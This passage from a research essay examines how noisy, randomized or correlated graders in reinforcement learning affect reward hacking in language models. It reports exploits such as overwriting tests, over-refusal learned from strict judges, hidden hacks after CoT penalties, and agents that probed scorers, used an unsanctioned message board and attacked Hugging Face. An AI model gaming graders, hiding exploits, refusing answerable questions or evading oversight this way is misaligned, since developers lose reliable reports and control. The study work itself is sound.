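Policies trained with random rejections declined about as many questions they could have answered as policies trained with judges, 26.6 per 100 new questions against 25.5. But the judges' errors, unlike the random rejections, concentrated the refusals on certain kinds of question, which overall accuracy and refusal rates did not show. Yue and Vance recommend checking a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and checking the policy's refusals the same way afterward.

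The main results cover only short factual questions. In one attempt on a different task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so nobody yet knows how widely policies inherit such refusals.

### What makes graders more independent

Graders whose errors overlap less should help, and the separately pretrained reward models did. But few developers can afford to pretrain several large models. Buying judges from different companies is cheaper, but may not be enough. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.9.

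Reducing the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective number of judges to about 3.5. To measure the correlation, the developer needs outputs whose true quality they know. These should include outputs from late in training, when the policy is most likely to have found errors that the judges share.

Changing how a judge reaches its verdict can help more. Zhou found that a judge told only to solve the problem again while looking at the proposed answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but accepted just 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before comparing the two. When the reward in self-play was based on committing first, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem, because it can still accept a wrong answer if it independently makes the same mistake. The answers must also be easy to compare, so the method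 wouldn't work for essays.

Yue and Vance avoided judges by using the untrained policy's own answers. They sampled 32 answers to each training question, and if at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The two models trained this way refused 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. Their overall reward, recalculated with the true answers, was within 0.2 points on a 100-point scale of the reward from training with an answer key. The method depends on agreement reliably indicating accuracy. In one of the six combinations of model and dataset, the model was often wrong even when 20 samples agreed, and it needed a cutoff of 27. A developer needs some questions with known answers to find the right cutoff.

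### Evidence from outside the panel

An outside anchor is a source of evidence about quality that doesn't depend on the graders. Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the true answers to a small share of the training problems. With answers to 10% of them, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run that had previously collapsed, and with only 1%, it declined slightly.

An earlier calculation showed that auditing 1% of outputs would not deter an exploit in ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a large penalty. This experiment left out that division, and its logarithmic reward had no lower limit. Suppose an exploit raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99.9% on ordinary problems, which increases the reward by 0.05. If a judge that sees the true answer gives the exploit's wrong answer a probability of 0.01%, the reward is −9.2. If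 this happens on 1% of problems, it lowers the average reward by 0.09, which is more than the exploit gains.

The developer therefore needs some problems with reliable answers and a reward that penalizes the policy for failing on them. The policy must also not be able to tell which problems these are, or it could learn to work honestly on them and exploit the judge on the rest.

Open-ended work has no answer key, so developers often use a stronger judge as the anchor. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in this judge's scores look exactly like an error that the whole panel shares, so the panel appears worse than it is. Two anchors would solve this if their errors were independent of each other and of the panel's, because the random errors would cancel out in the calculation. But such anchors are hard to find. The scores of two candidates had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems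 and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Even with a good anchor, the mathematics test would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers to give a useful guarantee, and it had 80.

Detecting one particular exploit may take far fewer comparisons. The preference data in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment had no bias toward lists, so people comparing outputs from late in training might soon have noticed the problem. But such comparisons help only if the raters don't share the graders' error. If both favor confident answers, the new ratings would agree with the graders' mistaken scores.

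## What a less exact signal costs in safety

So far, the main drawback of less exact feedback has been slower or weaker learning. Such feedback can also make a trained policy less safe, sometimes without lowering its test scores. Few experiments have measured this directly, so most of the arguments here are inferences from how training works, some supported by evidence about graders that weren't random.

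### False rejections and unfair tasks

A false rejection costs honest work its reward, which makes an exploit more attractive if it escapes such rejections.

Suppose a developer draws new tests at random, and some of them check behavior that the task never specified, so a correct program fails 30% of the time. A program that overwrites the function that tests it always passes. If the policy solves 70% of the problems, honest attempts score 0.49 on average instead of 0.70, and the exploit's advantage grows from 0.30 to 0.51.

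The effect also appears within a single GRPO group. In a group of eight programs where five are correct, one is an exploit and two fail, the six that pass each get an advantage of +0.58. If the verifier wrongly rejects two of the correct programs, the exploit's advantage rises to +1, and the two rejected programs get −1, the same as the real failures.

False rejections do less harm if the policy can't avoid them by exploiting the grader. Rad and colleagues tested such a case, and the policy still improved when 70% of correct programs were rejected.

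An impossible task is the extreme case, since only an exploit can earn any reward. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) on a cybersecurity benchmark that unintentionally included impossible tasks. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The agents had all been trained already, so the finding doesn't show what training on impossible tasks would teach them.

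One response is to make tasks fair. A fair task gives the policy the information it needs, and has a verifier that can tell success from failure. The result then depends on the policy's work and not on something outside its control. Developers can't guarantee this for every task, so they could also give the policy a right of appeal:

1. The policy reports that the task is impossible or the verifier is wrong. It attaches evidence that is easy to check, such as the name of a missing file, and estimates the probability that the appeal will succeed.
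2. A separate verifier decides. It passes difficult cases to more expensive verifiers, and the last of them go to a person.
3. If the appeal succeeds, the developer corrects the reward or discards the attempt.
4. Whatever the outcome, the policy receives a separate reward for the accuracy of its estimate.

For the last step, the developer can deduct $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Exaggerating the probability increases the average deduction. If an appeal has a 30% chance of success, the average deduction is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.57 for stating 90%.

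A policy could avoid the deduction by never appealing. To prevent this, the developer can interrupt some attempts at random and require an estimate, and can include tasks known to be impossible. The interruptions matter because a policy might learn to recognize the impossible tasks.

This design is speculative. A policy might learn to appeal whenever a task is hard, much as policies trained by strict judges learned to refuse questions they could answer. The design also conflicts with deliberate false rejections. If the appeals verifier has access to the exact verdict, every appeal against a flipped verdict succeeds, which cancels the noise. If the verifier upholds the flipped verdict, the policy loses reward for a correct complaint.

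Random audits don't have this problem, because chance decides only which outputs get a more careful check. The case for fair tasks depends on such audits, because an exploit that fools all the graders can go unnoticed indefinitely unless the developer audits some outputs that every grader accepted.

### Rare dangerous acts

Noise can also weaken what a policy learns from rare but serious acts. Suppose one output in 1,000 deletes a user's files to get past an error, and the grader catches this half the time. Rubric Dropout at 50% would have this effect if only one criterion covered such deletions, because the mask would omit that criterion half the time.

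Suppose a grader catches a dishonest act half the time, and the act earns 1 when missed and −1 when caught, for an average of 0. If honest work averages 0.5, it still earns more than the act, but only by 0.5, compared with 1.5 if the grader caught the act every time. If getting caught only reduces the reward to 0, the act also averages 0.5, and training does nothing to discourage it.

The weaker signal also takes longer to emerge. With half of the acts caught, the act's reward has a standard deviation of 1. For the gap of 0.5 to equal two standard errors,

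$$0.5=\frac{2\times1}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=16.$$

Collecting 16 examples takes about 16,000 outputs, or 62 steps of 256 outputs each. With a fully reliable grader, the first example, which appears after about four steps on average, already receives a clear −1.

A short run may therefore reinforce the act by chance. If the act occurs ten times, the grader has about a 5% chance of missing it at least eight times, in which case the act earns more on average than honest work. If a caught act earns 0 instead of −1, six misses are enough, and the chance of at least six is 38%.

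More likely, the act will stay about as common as it was. By Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure, it produces only 0.13 rewarded examples per step, so it should spread slowly if it spreads at all. But a policy that commits the act in one in 1,000 outputs will commit it 1,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day.

No experiment described so far tests an act this rare. Even the exploit that Li and colleagues' random audits failed to suppress initially appeared in about a quarter of outputs, which gave the policies far more examples to learn from.

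A developer can avoid much of this loss of safety by exempting dangerous acts from the randomness. The developer can keep the criteria that cover these acts in every mask and never flip a verdict that flags one. Plesner and colleagues did something similar for a minor fault by never flipping the penalty for presenting no code. An uncertainty penalty might add some protection if the reward models disagree about a dangerous act, but it would also discourage good outputs that are unusual.

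Exempting an act from random omission requires knowing about it in advance. General criteria might catch dangerous acts that nobody has anticipated, but random omission weakens those criteria.

### Losing sight of the exploit

Developers often discover exploitation from a growing gap between proxy and gold scores, which altering the proxy score can obscure.

Suppose a judge and a gold grader both pass 70% of outputs early in training. Later the judge passes 90% and the gold grader only 65%, a gap of 25 points. If the developer flips 20% of the judge's verdicts at random and records only the results, the recorded pass rate rises from 62% to 74%. It starts 8 points below the gold grader's pass rate and ends 9 points above it. Somewhere in between, the two rates are equal, although the policy is already exploiting the judge.

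Noise on individual scores makes it harder to find examples of exploits. Suppose a training step produces 768 outputs, as in Plesner and colleagues' runs, and eight of them are exploits that score 1.0 while the rest score 0.8. Without noise, a developer who reads the eight highest-scoring outputs will see all eight exploits. With noise that has a standard deviation of 1, even the top ten will include an exploit only about one time in six.

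Reward clustering can hide a change that affects every answer. It ranks answers only against others in the same group, so if a new exploit adds five points to every answer in the group, the ranks don't change. The reward model's original scores would show the increase.

The developer can address this by recording the unaltered score and using the altered one only for training. This takes almost no extra work when the grader produces an exact score first and the developer then adds noise, masks criteria or forms clusters. It is harder with a randomly drawn judge, because the other judges never score that output. The developer can still have the whole panel score a small sample of outputs at regular intervals.

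The unaltered score helps with detection only if it doesn't influence training in some other way. If the developer keeps the saved version of the policy with the highest unaltered score, exploits are favored again. The developer also needs a gold score, because the proxy score can keep rising either when the work improves or when the policy gets better at exploiting the grader.

Another way to notice exploits is to read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), where models sometimes mention the shortcuts they take. Training can damage this evidence too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

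During that run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a slight improvement.

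This accident shows that a penalty can reduce the signs of an exploit without reducing the exploit. The penalty was misdirected, not random, so the accident isn't evidence that noise makes models conceal exploits. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a related accident at Anthropic, in which the training signal reached the written reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

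### The exploits that remain

Varied grading works better against some exploits than others, because an exploit that fools every judge keeps its full reward. The table shows the average reward for three hypothetical exploits with a panel of ten judges. Honest work succeeds 35% of the time, and every judge accepts it when it succeeds.

| Judges that the exploit fools | One fixed judge that it fools | One random judge | Three random judges who must agree |
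|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the fixed judge, all three exploits earn the same reward, so the policy will probably settle on whichever one it already produces most often. If that is the exploit that fools three judges, a second judge drawn from the other nine would catch it 78% of the time. When three random judges must agree, only the exploit that fools every judge earns more reward than honest work, so a second judge from the panel would never catch it.

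Suppose training with the fixed judge leaves exploits in 40% of outputs, and varied grading reduces this to 15%. Suppose also that a second judge, checking each output after training, misses exploits in about 9% of the first policy's outputs and in 15% of the second's, which is every exploit the second policy produces. Varied grading would then cut exploits by more than half but increase the number that go undetected.

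Those percentages are invented, and no experiment has compared the two methods in this way, but some results suggest the same pattern. Policies in the monitor experiments became harder to detect as they trained, and some of Lyu and colleagues' policies shifted from one exploit to another that the judge accepted more often.

But a policy can learn an exploit that fools every judge even without varied grading. Zhou trained a policy with itself as the only judge, and the share of its wrong answers that three different judges unanimously accepted still rose. A developer who varies the grading and gets such an exploit might therefore have gotten it with a fixed judge too.

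The developer can reduce the risk by keeping at least one good grader out of training. This weakens the panel, because a grader reserved for checking the result can't also help set the reward. The reserved grader also becomes less useful if the developer repeatedly changes the training in response to its grades, for the same reason that a holdout set does. It can't detect errors that it shares with the panel.

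### What knowledge of the grader is worth

Random grading may also give a policy a stronger incentive to find out how its work will be graded. Suppose the developer picks one of two judges with equal probability. One exploit fools only the first judge and another fools only the second, while honest work succeeds 60% of the time with either. Without knowing which judge was picked, the policy earns 0.5 on average from either exploit and 0.6 from honest work. If it could find out, it could use the right exploit every time and earn 1.

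Knowing which judge was drawn is therefore worth 0.4 per output. With one fixed judge, the policy can learn the matching exploit from its rewards alone. With a drawn judge, a policy that can search files or run commands might look for the draw, and training would reinforce the outputs in which it succeeded.

A developer can prevent this simple version by drawing the judge only after the output is finished, when the policy can no longer act on the result. Information about the whole panel, such as which errors its members share, would still be useful to the policy. So would a way to tamper with the scoring program, since tampering yields the same reward whichever judge the developer draws.

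Knowledge of the grader matters more for models that use it when they choose what to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a test of how much a model does this. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then give both copies the same task. The more their behavior differs in the direction of those claims, the more the model depends on its beliefs about the grader. The claims are in training documents rather than the prompt because a model that reads them in its prompt might recognize a test.

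In one task, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest but can complete the work only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested two versions of the model saved during a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Documents the model learned from | Earlier version breaks the promise | Later version breaks the promise |
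|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both sets of documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since each lowered the earlier version's rate well below its level before fine-tuning. That would affect the rates more than the difference between them.

The model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference also rose on average across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied. Behavior changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set users against developers and didn't involve a grader. In a separate comparison, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit its tests raised the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33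 to 86 percentage points.

If such a model is uncertain how it will be graded and expects many different graders that agree only on good work, its safest option is to do the task well. But it may instead try to learn more about the grader if it can.

OpenAI has published examples of written reasoning in which models consider both the grader and the risk of detection. In an impossible coding task, one model speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. In another task, where the instructions ruled out using code, the model considered whether anyone would notice if it did, concluded that they would, and decided to obey. It complied because it expected to be checked, and that reason would disappear if it became confident that nobody was checking.

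The agents that METR investigated went much further. About 1,200 of them were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

The agents didn't know exactly how the evaluation would score them. They soon had a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any answer obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Expecting one seems to have discouraged the agents from simply submitting those answers, but it also gave them a reason to study the scorer and look for ways to alter the records.

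METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze more than 1,000 very long transcripts. The investigators' conclusion about motive is a judgment based on that analysis.

Neither investigation shows that random grading causes models to seek information about their graders. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about a grader's preferences, not how predictable it was. In the OpenAI incident, nothing suggests that the scoring was random. The agents didn't know the rules, and many had no honest way to succeed. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same average rewards, one scored by a fixed formula and the other by a random draw. Researchers could then apply Højmark and colleagues' method to both and count how often each searched for details of its grader.
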